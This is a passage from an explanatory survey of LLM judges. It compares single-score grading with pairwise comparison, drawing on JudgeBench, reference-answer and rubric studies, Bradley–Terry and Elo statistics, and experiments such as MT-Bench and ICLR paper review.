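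No model was best at everything. GPT-4o had the highest averages, but the open model Mixtral 8x22B did better on SummEval, with a correlation of 0.54 compared with GPT-4o's 0.35. Results also varied within a single task. When the judges had to pick the answer that followed an instruction, Mixtral 8x22B had a kappa of 0.72 on ordinary pairs and only 0.20 on pairs built to mislead.

These models are old, and newer ones do better on at least some kinds of work. For the 14 political science tasks, Nakamura, Tan and Yean each labelled 100 texts per study without discussing them, and 13 models labelled the same texts from the same instructions. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the people about as often as the people agreed with each other. They also tended to disagree on the texts that divided the people. But all of these tasks were yes-or-no classifications, and a judge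 of generated text often has to make finer distinctions.

### When the judge can't solve the problem

Some tasks are hard for a judge even though the criterion is clear. A judge told to "pick the correct answer" may have to go by how convincing each answer looks if it doesn't know which is correct.

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a judge can tell a correct response from an incorrect one. They took difficult questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one, which produced 350 pairs. Both responses in a pair came from the same model, so differences in style gave the judge little help.

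GPT-4o picked the correct response in 56.6% of pairs, the reasoning model o3-mini in 80.9%, and the Prometheus 2 models in 35% to 40%. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as wrong, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score only 25%. GPT-4o scored well above that, but a judge that always chose by some irrelevant feature, such as length, could score about 50%.

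Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the problems. Three were about as good at solving as at judging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was somewhat better at judging. Solving and judging scores differed more within individual subjects. All four models were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, but better at writing correct programs than at telling them from faulty ones.

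Those scores are far out of date. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, ran JudgeBench again in late 2026:

| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% |

Subramanian averaged the results from both orders, which is more lenient than the original rule but probably explains only a small part of the rise. Reasoning first raised the score of even a small model, Qwen3.5-4B (4 billion parameters), from 65.6% to 84.0%. So the best judges now have little trouble with the 350 questions, though harder questions could still be difficult for them.

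Another model can also solve the problem for the judge. Subramanian tested 14 decision models, which give probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text, so they can't work through a problem in writing. Eleven of them scored between 69% and 85% on JudgeBench when given only the two responses. The same eleven scored between 90% and 93% when GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer for each question and they only had to check whether each response agreed with it.

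### What a reference answer can replace

If a reference answer removes the hard part of grading, a cheap judge should be nearly as good as an expensive one. Lin (2026) tested this in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* by keeping the rubric fixed and changing the judge on 24 open questions from Taiwan's national examinations. Lin's "rubric" includes the official answer and any published marking criteria.

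Two fairly cheap models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and then graded every set of answers three times. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. More reasoning changed a judge's average score by at most 0.006 of full marks. When Lin added two stronger models as judges, they gave much the same grades.

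Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and had the six cheap judges grade the same answers again. The intraclass correlation in the table is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. A value of 1 means that the choice of judge makes no difference.

| What the judge received with the question | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and score levels | 0.880 |
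| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| None of these | 0.628 |

The detailed criteria made almost no difference when the judge had the official answer. Without that answer, scores rose by 0.074 of full marks and extra reasoning began to help. Judges could still tell good answers from poor ones on a mathematics question and a civics question, which they could solve themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread in scores between answers shrank to about a third.

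This is good evidence that judges with an answer key agree with each other. Similarly, in *Magis-Bench* (2026), four leading models used the official rubrics to grade Brazilian examinations for court judges and ranked 23 models in nearly the same order. But no human graded Lin's answers, so the judges could share the same mistakes. Lin's judges did get the extremes right, always giving a blank sheet zero and giving the official answers an average of 0.990 of full marks. The essay results were less reassuring, because all six writers' essays got almost the same marks whatever the judge received. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart.

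*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared judges with expert human graders. Each judge received an olympiad problem, a reference solution and a proof written by a model. On 200 proofs, the cheap open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts' pass-or-fail decisions 87.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7, which cost about 100 times as much, agreed 85.5% of the time. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time, so the kappas of 0.716 and 0.680 are more informative. The sample is too small to show which judge is better.

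Grayzel also cites a study without reference solutions, in which cheap judges were about 10% less accurate than leading ones. Even with the solutions, the expensive judges' rankings of the proofs correlated more strongly with the experts' (0.70 to 0.72) than the cheap judges' did (0.62 to 0.68). A reference solution seems to replace more of the skill needed to decide whether a proof works than of the skill needed to decide how good it is.

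### Where a rubric isn't enough

*RealMath-Eval* reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with Lin's. Its judges, which also had a reference solution and a rubric with marks for each step, graded 224 exam answers by high-school students. The best judge gave the same mark as the expert on only 37.9% of answers. A second person who graded 50 of the answers gave the same mark as the expert on 82% of them.

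The choice of judge also mattered. Qwen 3.5 Plus was off by two or more marks on 26% of answers and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 49%, while the second human grader was never off by that much. These errors probably don't come mainly from an inability to solve the problems, since leading models solve high-school mathematics almost perfectly.

One difference between the studies is who wrote the answers. Models wrote all the work in Lin's and Grayzel's studies. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the *RealMath-Eval* judges, matched the expert's mark on 67.6% of model-written solutions but 37.7% of students' solutions to the same problems. Students make more varied mistakes and skip more steps. Their answers were also handwritten, so transcription errors may have added to the gap. In contrast, Bavaresco and colleagues found better agreement on human writing than on machine writing, but their human and machine texts came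 from different tasks.

Gemini 3 Pro was off by two or more marks on 64 answers. In 26 of these, it disagreed with the human grader about how serious a mistake was, often giving partial credit after a calculation error where the human gave none. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual layout. An experienced teacher knows how strictly to apply a marking scheme in such cases, but the scheme may not specify this.

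Other judges are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, an LLM judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. Nearly all of its errors were rejections of answers that people accepted. It rejected 15% of those answers, often because they were right but less specific than they could have been. A prompt that offers only "correct or incorrect" doesn't specify how much detail a correct answer needs.

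A reference answer can make a judge less accurate. In Subramanian's tests on RewardBench 2, where the judge must find the best of four responses, the four strongest decision models did worse when they checked each response against a reference than when they chose among the responses directly. DReX-Max, the most accurate of them, fell from 87.0% to 81.8%. The reference changes the criterion from "which is best" to "which agrees with this answer", and the two criteria can differ when a request has many good answers.

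*AgentJudgeBench*, which tests judges on tasks where an AI agent must use software tools, also found that supplying the known correct result sometimes reduced agreement, while structured rubrics improved it by up to 6.5 points. In Lin's exams, by contrast, the criteria added almost nothing to the official answer. An agent can often reach the same goal in several ways, so a list of requirements may be more useful for these tasks than one correct example.

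Sometimes a written criterion means different things to different people. SummEval's experts and crowd workers rated the same summaries with the same instructions, but Narayanan found almost no correlation between the two groups' average ratings, at most 0.072 on any of the four criteria. The crowd workers agreed well among themselves, so their ratings weren't just noise. The experts had a second round in which they could see each other's scores, which may explain some of the difference.

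Narayanan also tried judges of increasing size, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their average correlation with the experts rose from 0.133 to 0.550, while their correlation with the crowd workers never exceeded 0.053. Giving the same criteria to a larger one of these models would therefore not have reproduced the crowd's ratings.

Clearer instructions can fix part of the problem. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague set of coding rules, people agreed more with each other and with the models. But some judgments depend on a threshold that is hard to put into words. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) had four recent models judge whether AI agents' replies left out important details, and the models often disagreed about which details mattered. Every pair of judges agreed more once the prompt included human annotations of other responses to the same request. However, people have to annotate examples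 for each request, which brings back some of the work that prompting was meant to avoid.

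## What statistical theory says about scoring and comparing

Researchers studied how to turn comparisons into measurements long before LLMs existed, using people's judgments of handwriting and the results of chess games. Their models convert wins and losses into a scale and predict when comparing works better than scoring.

### From wins to strengths

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples many times doesn't always pick the same one. In Thurstone's model, the apparent quality of each sample varies around a typical value, and the one that looks better at that moment wins. The variation often changes the winner if the samples are close in quality and rarely does if they are far apart, so the share of wins gives the distance between them:

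S₁ − S₂ = x √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the typical values, σ₁ and σ₂ are how much each sample's apparent quality varies, and r is the correlation between the two variations. The share of wins determines x through the normal curve. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, every sample varies by the same amount and r is zero, so the distance is 1.41x in units of σ. If the first sample wins 76% of the time, x is 0.71 and the samples are one σ apart.

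The Bradley–Terry model does the same job with a simpler curve. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered in 1952. Each text i has a strength aᵢ, and the probability that text i beats text j is:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aᵢ − aⱼ)))

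Two items of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. The stronger item's chance rises to 62% when the gap in strength is 0.5, and to 88% when the gap is 2. Hamilton and colleagues note that this model and Thurstone's usually give very similar results.

The formula also predicts results for pairs nobody has compared, because the odds multiply. If the odds that A beats B are 2 to 1 and the odds that B beats C are 3 to 1, A should beat C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time.

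To see how a program finds the strengths, suppose a judge compares three texts, 15 times per pair:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| B | 4 | – | 11 | 15 |
| C | 4 | 4 | – | 8 |

The program starts with equal strengths, which predict 15 wins for each text. A won 22 and C won only 8, so the program raises A's strength and lowers C's. It keeps adjusting the strengths until the predicted totals match the real ones. With C's strength set to 0, B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.39.

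These strengths predict that A beats B 10 times, B beats C 10 times and A beats C 12 times. This gives the right total wins for each text, but each prediction is off by one, since the actual count was 11 for every pair. Much larger errors would suggest that a single strength per text can't describe the judge's preferences.

A text that wins every comparison has no finite strength, because a higher value would always fit the results better. For every text to have a finite strength, any division of the texts into two groups must leave each group with at least one win against the other.

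Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same kind of formula but update after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. K sets how fast ratings move. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.5 is about 87 points.

Suppose two chatbots start with Elo ratings of 1500 and K is 32. A wins the first comparison, rising to 1516 while B falls to 1484. B wins the second and, as the slight underdog, gains 17.5 points, finishing at 1501.5 to A's 1498.5. A Bradley–Terry fit would give them equal scores. Giving recent games more weight makes sense if a player's skill changes, but a fixed chatbot doesn't improve between comparisons. According to Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, the Chatbot Arena team chose Bradley–Terry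 because Elo scores depended heavily on the order of the comparisons.

### What comparison removes and what it loses

A simple model of a single score has four parts:

score = round(quality + offset + noise)

The offset is how lenient or harsh the judge is, and the noise is random error. Suppose two texts have true qualities of 3.1 and 3.4, and the judge is too lenient by 0.5. Without noise, the judge's impressions are 3.6 and 3.9, which both round to a score of 4. If the judge compares the texts directly, the offset cancels out because it raises both equally. The difference of 0.3 is also not lost to rounding, so the better text wins unless noise reverses the result. Thurstone described the same cancellation in people comparing handwriting samples, where a judge in a generous mood overrates both.

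Removing a judge's offset improves a ranking only if the offset varies between texts, for example when a teacher gets stricter over an afternoon or different judges score different texts. A constant offset doesn't change the order. An LLM judge with a fixed prompt starts each call fresh, so its offset should vary less. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) fits this explanation. It cites evidence that people are more accurate when they compare, because they use rating scales inconsistently, but it found no such advantage for LLMs on three datasets. Expected scores from a prompt with five examples did at least as well as comparisons.

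Rounding seems to matter more, since it can produce ties between responses that the judge is able to tell apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different numbers, and 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. GPT-5 then compared pairs directly. Where the scores had tied but the reference standard preferred one response, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases.

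A stronger judge can score less accurately when many of its scores tie. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two models judge descriptions of a simulated lander. The stronger model ranked the descriptions more accurately than the weaker one but scored them less accurately, because it gave so many 0s and 9s that half of its test pairs tied.

Comparison lacks a fixed zero point. Adding 10 to every Bradley–Terry strength leaves the gaps between them, and therefore the predicted wins, unchanged. A comparison still produces a winner when both texts are bad, and it can do so when they are nearly equal. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini kept picking winners between two sets of responses whose average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10.

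The missing zero point also means strengths from different requests aren't comparable. The best of ten poor answers to one question can have the same strength as the best of ten excellent answers to another. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) fixed this for search results by combining both formats. A judge's relative ratings set the order of the documents for each query. The judge also answered five yes-or-no questions about each document, from whether its topic was related to the query to whether it covered the topic in depth. A statistical model used those answers to shift and stretch each query's strengths onto a common scale without changing the order.

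This step raised the correlation between a query's average strength and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The yes-or-no answers alone would have left many documents tied, so each format added information the other lacked.

### When each format estimates quality better

Comparison gets rid of rounding, but each verdict contains little information because a comparison without ties has only two possible outcomes, while a score can have many. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, worked out how these two effects balance.

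They assumed that a score equals the text's true quality plus a random error of typical size σ_c. In a comparison, the judge sees the difference between two texts' qualities plus a random error of typical size σ_o, and reports only which text seems better. They also assumed that all errors are independent and follow a normal curve, that their typical size within each format is the same for every text, that σ_o is known, and that no text's quality is more than B from the average. Both formats get the same large number of judgments, n, spread evenly over the d texts for scoring and over all their pairs for comparing.

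With scores, the average squared error per text is σ_c² × d/n. For example, 1,000 scores for 100 texts give each text ten scores, and averaging them cuts the squared error to a tenth. For comparisons, Shah and colleagues proved that the error of the best method, in the worst case, lies between two limits:

0.0008κ × σ_o² × d/n and (5/κ²) × σ_o² × d/n

The value of κ depends on B and σ_o and is at most 0.25. It shrinks as the range of quality grows relative to the noise, because when two items differ greatly in quality, the better one almost always wins, and the result gives little information about the size of the gap.

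Because d/n appears in every expression, the better format depends on the noise and the range of quality, not on how many texts or judgments there are. But even with κ at 0.25, the theorem guarantees that comparison is better only if scoring errors are about nine times as large as comparison errors, and that scoring is better only if scoring errors are about 70 times smaller than comparison errors. Nearly every realistic case falls in between, and a follow-up, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), leaves the exact boundary open.

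For texts of similar quality, a standard large-sample approximation is more useful. It puts the squared error from comparisons at about 0.79 × σ_o² × d/n, so comparison is better if σ_o is less than about 1.13 times σ_c. If a judge compared two texts by scoring each separately and subtracting, the two errors would combine and σ_o would be 1.41 times σ_c, so scoring would be better. Comparison is therefore worth using only if seeing the texts side by side makes the judgment more precise, or if rounding has made the scores much worse.

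Comparing often makes people's judgments more precise. Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments, each with 100 online workers who either gave numbers or compared pairs. They then converted the numbers into comparisons to see which format produced more errors. When workers judged how much of a box a circle filled, 18% of the comparisons derived from numbers were wrong, versus 6% of the direct ones. In the 2014 paper, direct comparison had fewer errors on all seven tasks. In the 2015 paper, the gaps were smaller on some tasks, and numbers did slightly better for rating advertising taglines.

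The 2014 paper also used the answers of five workers at a time to estimate the true values for three tasks:

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Kendall's tau, comparing | Kendall's tau, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |

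Comparison gave a better order every time, but on spelling mistakes the two formats estimated the values equally well. The researchers rescaled both sets of estimates to the range of the true values, so the table doesn't show whether comparisons alone could recover the actual number of mistakes.

Shah and colleagues advise using a few items with known answers to measure the noise in both formats before choosing between them. This is good advice for LLM judges too, because they break several of the theorem's assumptions.

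The most important assumption is that errors are independent. If one worker overrates long answers, the next may not, so averaging over workers reduces the error. An LLM judge that overrates long answers will probably do so on every call. A long text then gains an unfair advantage in all 99 of its comparisons with other texts, and more calls make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Averaging repeated scores has the same problem.

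The model also assumes that the order of the texts doesn't matter and that a text's apparent quality doesn't depend on the text beside it. But many judges have position bias, and Thurstone noted that an unusually fine sample can make its neighbour look worse, though he expected this effect to be slight for complex material such as handwriting. Finally, the theorem's scores aren't rounded, which makes scoring look better than it is for a judge that gives only whole numbers.

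### The cost of comparing

Scoring 100 texts once takes 100 calls. Comparing every pair takes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 calls, or 9,900 if each pair is judged in both orders. The workers in Shah's experiments were usually faster at comparing than at scoring, but an LLM judge that compares processes two texts per prompt instead of one.

The same 9,900 calls could produce 99 scores per text. A study that tests all possible comparisons against one score per text is therefore testing the effect of using more calls as well as the effect of the format.

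Developers can save calls by comparing only some of the pairs:

| Method for 100 texts | Calls | Calls with order swaps | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each text once | 100 | – | The judge uses the scale consistently |
| Compare all pairs | 4,950 | 9,900 | One strength per text describes the preferences |
| Compare each text with 10 others | 500 | 1,000 | The same, and the pairs link all the texts well |
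| Compare each text with one outside baseline | 100 | 200 | Results against the baseline predict results between texts |
| Sort by merging ranked lists | At most 573 | At most 1,146 | Each verdict is right, and there are no cycles |
| Knockout tournament | 99 | 198 | The same, and only the winner matters |

**Sampling pairs.** If every text is compared with every other, counting wins is enough. If only some pairs are compared, one text may be matched against weaker texts than another, and the Bradley–Terry model corrects for that. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that the two methods gave almost identical results with all pairs, but Bradley–Terry was slightly better with a subset.

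The choice of pairs also matters. Shah and colleagues showed in 2015 that comparing each text with a few well-spread others is about as accurate as spreading the same number of judgments over all pairs. A chain, in which each text is compared only with its neighbours, is much worse because errors build up along it. Linking two large groups by a single pair is also a poor design, because the estimated gap between the groups then depends on that pair alone.

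*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that saves more calls by using the judge's probabilities instead of only its verdicts. A 95% preference suggests a larger gap between the texts than a 55% one. The method can also pick the next pair that should reduce uncertainty most. With many texts, comparing as few as 2% of the pairs worked about as well as comparing all of them. A set of 100 texts may need more than 2%, because that would be only 99 pairs, the fewest that can link all the texts.

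They also offer a substitute for order swaps. If the judge gives the first text a 60% chance of winning on average, the program treats 60% as an even result. This halves the number of calls, but it assumes that the bias is about the same for every pair and that better texts don't appear first more often than second.

**Using a fixed baseline.** Many chatbot benchmarks compare every system with the same baseline system and report a win rate, usually counting a tie as half a win. A chatbot that wins 300 of 500 comparisons, ties 100 and loses 100 has a win rate of 70%. A fixed baseline works less well for ranking 100 answers to a single request, because one verdict per answer only sorts them into wins, ties and losses. Ranking the answers within each group would require the judge's probabilities or repeated calls.

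In theory, a fixed baseline is an efficient design, and Shah and colleagues put it in the same class as comparing all pairs. But their result assumes a limited range of quality, so that no contest is too one-sided. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a baseline that is too strong can produce a ranking that agrees less with one based on all pairs. They tried each of 22 models as the baseline on 750 requests. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the strongest model, o3, was the worst baseline, with a Kendall's tau of 0.818, compared with 0.957 for the best, the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B.

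When o3 was the baseline, it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests, so those requests didn't help rank the others. Very weak baselines were also uninformative because they often lost to every model. Even with a good baseline, 750 requests were too few to distinguish models of similar quality. To detect that one model does better than another on 55% of the requests where their results differ, a developer would need about 1,000 requests with the most informative baseline and almost 1,400 with o3.

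A sorting method needs fewer calls to the judge than comparing every pair, because it uses earlier results to choose the next pair. If A beats B and B beats C, it ranks A above C without comparing them. This is a problem if the judge would have preferred C to A, and such cycles do occur. A wrong verdict can also put a text in the wrong place with no later comparison to correct it. A knockout tournament needs even fewer calls, but the second-best text may be eliminated in the first round if it is paired with the best.

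### Predictions that experiments can test

If rounding is the main weakness of single scores, comparing two texts should help most when their printed scores tie, and using expected scores instead of printed ones should close much of the gap between scoring and comparing. If comparing still does better, seeing both texts must itself improve the judgment.

Comparison should help more when the texts are divided among several judges with different offsets than when one judge evaluates them all with the same prompt. It should not help decide whether a text meets a pass mark.

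A judge's preference for length or confident wording should bias both scores and comparisons, and averaging more calls should not remove it. The theory doesn't predict which format is biased more, because that depends on whether the second text draws attention to the irrelevant feature or gives the judge a better standard to measure against. Only experiments that change the style of a text can determine this.

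The Bradley–Terry model also predicts which pairs a judge should contradict itself on. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, point out that the model predicts reversed verdicts on two nearly equal texts, because each has about a 50% chance of winning. A reversal on two texts with a strength gap of 4 should happen less than 2% of the time, so frequent reversals there would indicate a fault in the judge. Errors on pairs with a large gap should also damage a ranking more than errors on close pairs. Two judges could therefore agree with people on the same percentage of pairs and still produce rankings of very different quality.

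## Studies that check both formats against people

A direct way to choose between scoring and comparing is to have one model do both on the same texts and see which results come closer to people's judgments. Researchers who have tried this disagree about which format does better. Some used models that could barely handle a rating scale, and others used much stronger ones. They also used the models for different tasks, such as picking the better of two answers, producing a full ranking or making a pass-or-fail decision.

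### GPT-4 and the chatbots of 2023

Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six chatbots to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, which cover writing, role play, mathematics, programming and other subjects. Each question has a follow-up. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes.

GPT-4 compared the same pairs in both orders, and the researchers counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. GPT-4 also scored each answer separately, and the researchers converted each pair of scores into a verdict so they could check it against people's votes. The table shows how often GPT-4's verdicts on the first questions matched those votes. The last column covers only cases where both GPT-4 and the people picked a winner.

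| Whose verdicts | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 comparing, and a person | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 scoring, and a person | 60% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Two random guessers | 33% | 50% |

Comparison agreed with people more often than scoring did only when ties counted, because GPT-4's scores tied more often than its comparisons. Both GPT-4 and the person picked a winner in 64% of cases when GPT-4 compared the texts, and in 58% when it scored them. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 97% of the time. This fits the prediction from statistical theory that comparing helps most where printed scores tie.

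The follow-up questions gave similar results, as did 3,000 votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website, where GPT-4 agreed with people 64% of the time when comparing and 60% when scoring. Without ties, the figures were 87% and 85%. Zheng and colleagues accepted the small loss in agreement and used single scores for MT-Bench's own results because scoring takes far fewer calls.

GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that it judges better than a person. Suppose each person independently gives the majority's verdict 90% of the time. Two people would then agree on 82% of pairs, while a judge that always gave the majority's verdict would agree with each person on 90%. A judge can therefore exceed the rate of agreement between people just by being less erratic than a single rater.

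The 85% also depends on which chatbots were in the test. GPT-4's agreement with people was about 70% for closely matched chatbots and nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six chatbots were mostly unequal in quality. GPT-4 gave its own answers an average score of 8.99 out of 10, and gave 2.61 to those of LLaMA-13B, a model with no chat training. A developer checking whether a new version of a chatbot is slightly better than the last one should expect agreement closer to 70%.

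### Small judges that could compare but not score

Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, found a much larger advantage for comparison, with much weaker judges. The judges were four sizes of FlanT5, from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, and Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion. The texts were summaries of news articles and podcasts, replies in conversations, and sentences generated from structured data. The study measured the Spearman correlation between the judges' results and existing human ratings of these texts.

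For scoring, the judge output a number from 1 to 10. For comparison, it saw every pair of texts in both orders, and a program ranked the texts by their share of wins. Apart from ChatGPT, the best scorer on SummEval's news summaries was the FlanT5 model with 3 billion parameters. Its scores had correlations of 0.04 to 0.20 with human judgments of coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. With comparison, most models of that size or larger reached 0.30 to 0.50. The 3-billion model did about as well by comparing summaries as ChatGPT, a far larger model, did by scoring them.

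The small models seem to have had more trouble using the rating scale than judging the summaries. The same FlanT5 model had correlations of 0.34 to 0.47 under GPTScore, which doesn't require the model to write a number. So the model had information about quality, but its written scores reflected little of it.

G-Eval's detailed prompts and expected scores also improved scoring, raising the larger Llama model's average correlation over the four criteria from 0.07 to 0.35. Liusie and colleagues still found comparison better in most cases, but it used more model calls. Each SummEval article has 16 summaries, which take 16 scores or 240 comparisons. The researchers also sampled each score at a temperature of 1, whereas they chose the more probable label for each comparison. Some of the gap between the formats therefore comes from comparison's extra calls and lower noise.

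These results are a good reason to prefer comparison over scoring when the judge is a small, old model. They provide little evidence about a current model that can use a scale from 1 to 10 without difficulty.

*Aligning with Human Judgement* (2024) argues more generally for comparison. It finds that calibration methods, which correct systematic errors in a judge's scores, don't bring the scores close enough to human judgments, even with human-labelled examples to learn from. It instead proposes PairS, which searches for the ranking that best fits the judge's pairwise preferences and uses the judge's uncertainty to limit the number of comparisons.

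The argument is strongest where a judge orders texts badly. If only the placement is wrong, a simple correction may be enough.

### Conference papers and the cut-off

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini assess papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. They found that the model's main fault was where it placed papers on the scoring scale. The human standard was each paper's average reviewer score. Their first sample had 232 papers, chosen to cover the reviewers' 1-to-10 scale fairly evenly.

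The judge saw only a paper's title and abstract. For the format Huang and Zhou call direct rating, it scored one paper at a time from 1 to 10. Its instructions described 5 and 6 as borderline and 7 and 8 as worth accepting. For the comparison format, it judged 1,160 pairs, so each paper appeared in ten comparisons on average. A program turned the results into Elo ratings, then rescaled them so that the lowest became 1 and the highest 10. A score of at least 6 counted as acceptance, whether it came from the reviewers or the judge.

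The two formats ranked the papers about equally well, with correlations of 0.422 for direct rating and 0.410 for Elo, a difference well within chance. But their decisions differed greatly. Of the 232 papers, the reviewers had scored 140 below 6. Direct rating put 6 of those 140 papers (4.3%) below that score, and Elo put 93 (66.4%) below it.

Direct rating failed because GPT-4o-mini gave 97% of the papers a score between 6 and 8. All three reviewers gave a 1 to a paper on mapping how a scientific field develops, but GPT-4o-mini gave it a 7, a fairly ordinary score for this judge. Most of the difference between strong and weak papers lay above the cut-off.

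Huang and Zhou then repeated the test on all 11,513 papers that had reviewer scores. They averaged three direct ratings per paper and used 25 comparisons per paper for Elo. Since each comparison covers two papers, that is 12.5 calls per paper. For the accept-or-reject decisions, they excluded withdrawn papers, which left 8,655. Reviewers had scored 59.5% of these below 6.

This time they also tried a separate cut-off for each format, chosen so that the judge would reject about the same share of papers as the reviewers had. This raised the cut-off for direct rating from 6 to 7.67.

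| Full set of papers | Direct rating | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with reviewers | 0.204 | 0.142 |
| Below-threshold papers flagged, cut-off of 6 | 0.5% | 61.4% |
| Kappa, cut-off of 6 | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| Kappa, matched cut-off | 0.112 | 0.079 |
| Calls per paper | 3 | 12.5 |

Moving the cut-off doesn't change how either method orders the papers. Direct rating's kappa rose from almost nothing to 0.112, so it had failed earlier because the cut-off was in the wrong place for its ratings. Elo's kappa hardly changed because its ratings were already at about the right level. Once the cut-off suited both methods, direct rating had the higher kappa because it ordered the papers better, and it used about a quarter as many model calls as Elo.

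Elo's good placement was also partly luck. Wins and losses only compare papers with each other, so the level of the ratings came from the researchers' decision to rescale them to run from 1 to 10. That puts a typical paper near the middle of the scale, whatever its quality. Even if every submission had been excellent, the same procedure would have given many of them less than 6.

Direct rating led on the full set with an average of three scores, even though Elo used more calls. Huang and Zhou also compared the formats on the smaller sample, using five calls per paper for each. The average of five direct ratings had a rank correlation of 0.482, against 0.410 for Elo, and a kappa of 0.296 against 0.225 when the cut-offs were matched. With the cut-off left at 6, averaging did not improve direct rating's kappa, which stayed at about 0.05 because the scores were still too high.

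A developer can't always match the cut-off this precisely, because that requires knowing what share of texts should fail. With either format, the developer can estimate that share from a small set of texts that people have passed or failed.

Neither format was good enough to decide which papers to accept. Rejecting every paper would have matched the reviewers on 59.5% of decisions, compared with 57.7% for direct rating and 55.6% for Elo with matched cut-offs. Human reviewers aren't very consistent, but one reviewer's scores had a kappa of 0.341 with the average of the others, about three times the kappa for direct rating.

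The main judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a small, weak model from 2024. Its results may not carry over to a current leading model, which might use more of the scale when scoring or be more accurate when comparing. Huang and Zhou tried two other models on the 232 papers, with shorter prompts for the comparisons. Llama 3.3 70B had correlations close to zero in both formats, while GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.194 with direct rating and 0.035 with Elo. None of the three models was clearly better at ranking papers by comparing them than by rating them, but two of the models could hardly rank the papers at all.

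The abstract-only input matters just as much. Reviewers judge a paper's experiments and proofs, which the model never saw, and authors write abstracts to make their work look good. That may be one reason the scores were so high and so similar. Huang and Zhou also gave the model 200-to-300-word summaries of the full papers, and the results were worse. But the summaries left out a great deal, and the model didn't read a whole paper in any version of the test.

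The choice of papers affected the results too. Elo's kappa at the cut-off of 6 was 0.267 on the first sample and 0.076 on the full set, although reviewers had rejected about the same share of papers in both. The first sample had many clearly good or clearly bad papers. In the full set, 61% had average scores from 5 to just under 7, close to the cut-off, where a small error changes the decision. As with MT-Bench's unequal chatbots, a test with many easy cases makes a judge look better than it would in ordinary use.

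### Legal answers at three quality levels

Comparison did much better in a study of legal work. In *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade legal writing, Nagl (2026) considers pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics for ranking answers. The main evidence comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practising lawyers judged answers to 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as revising a contract clause or analysing a court order.

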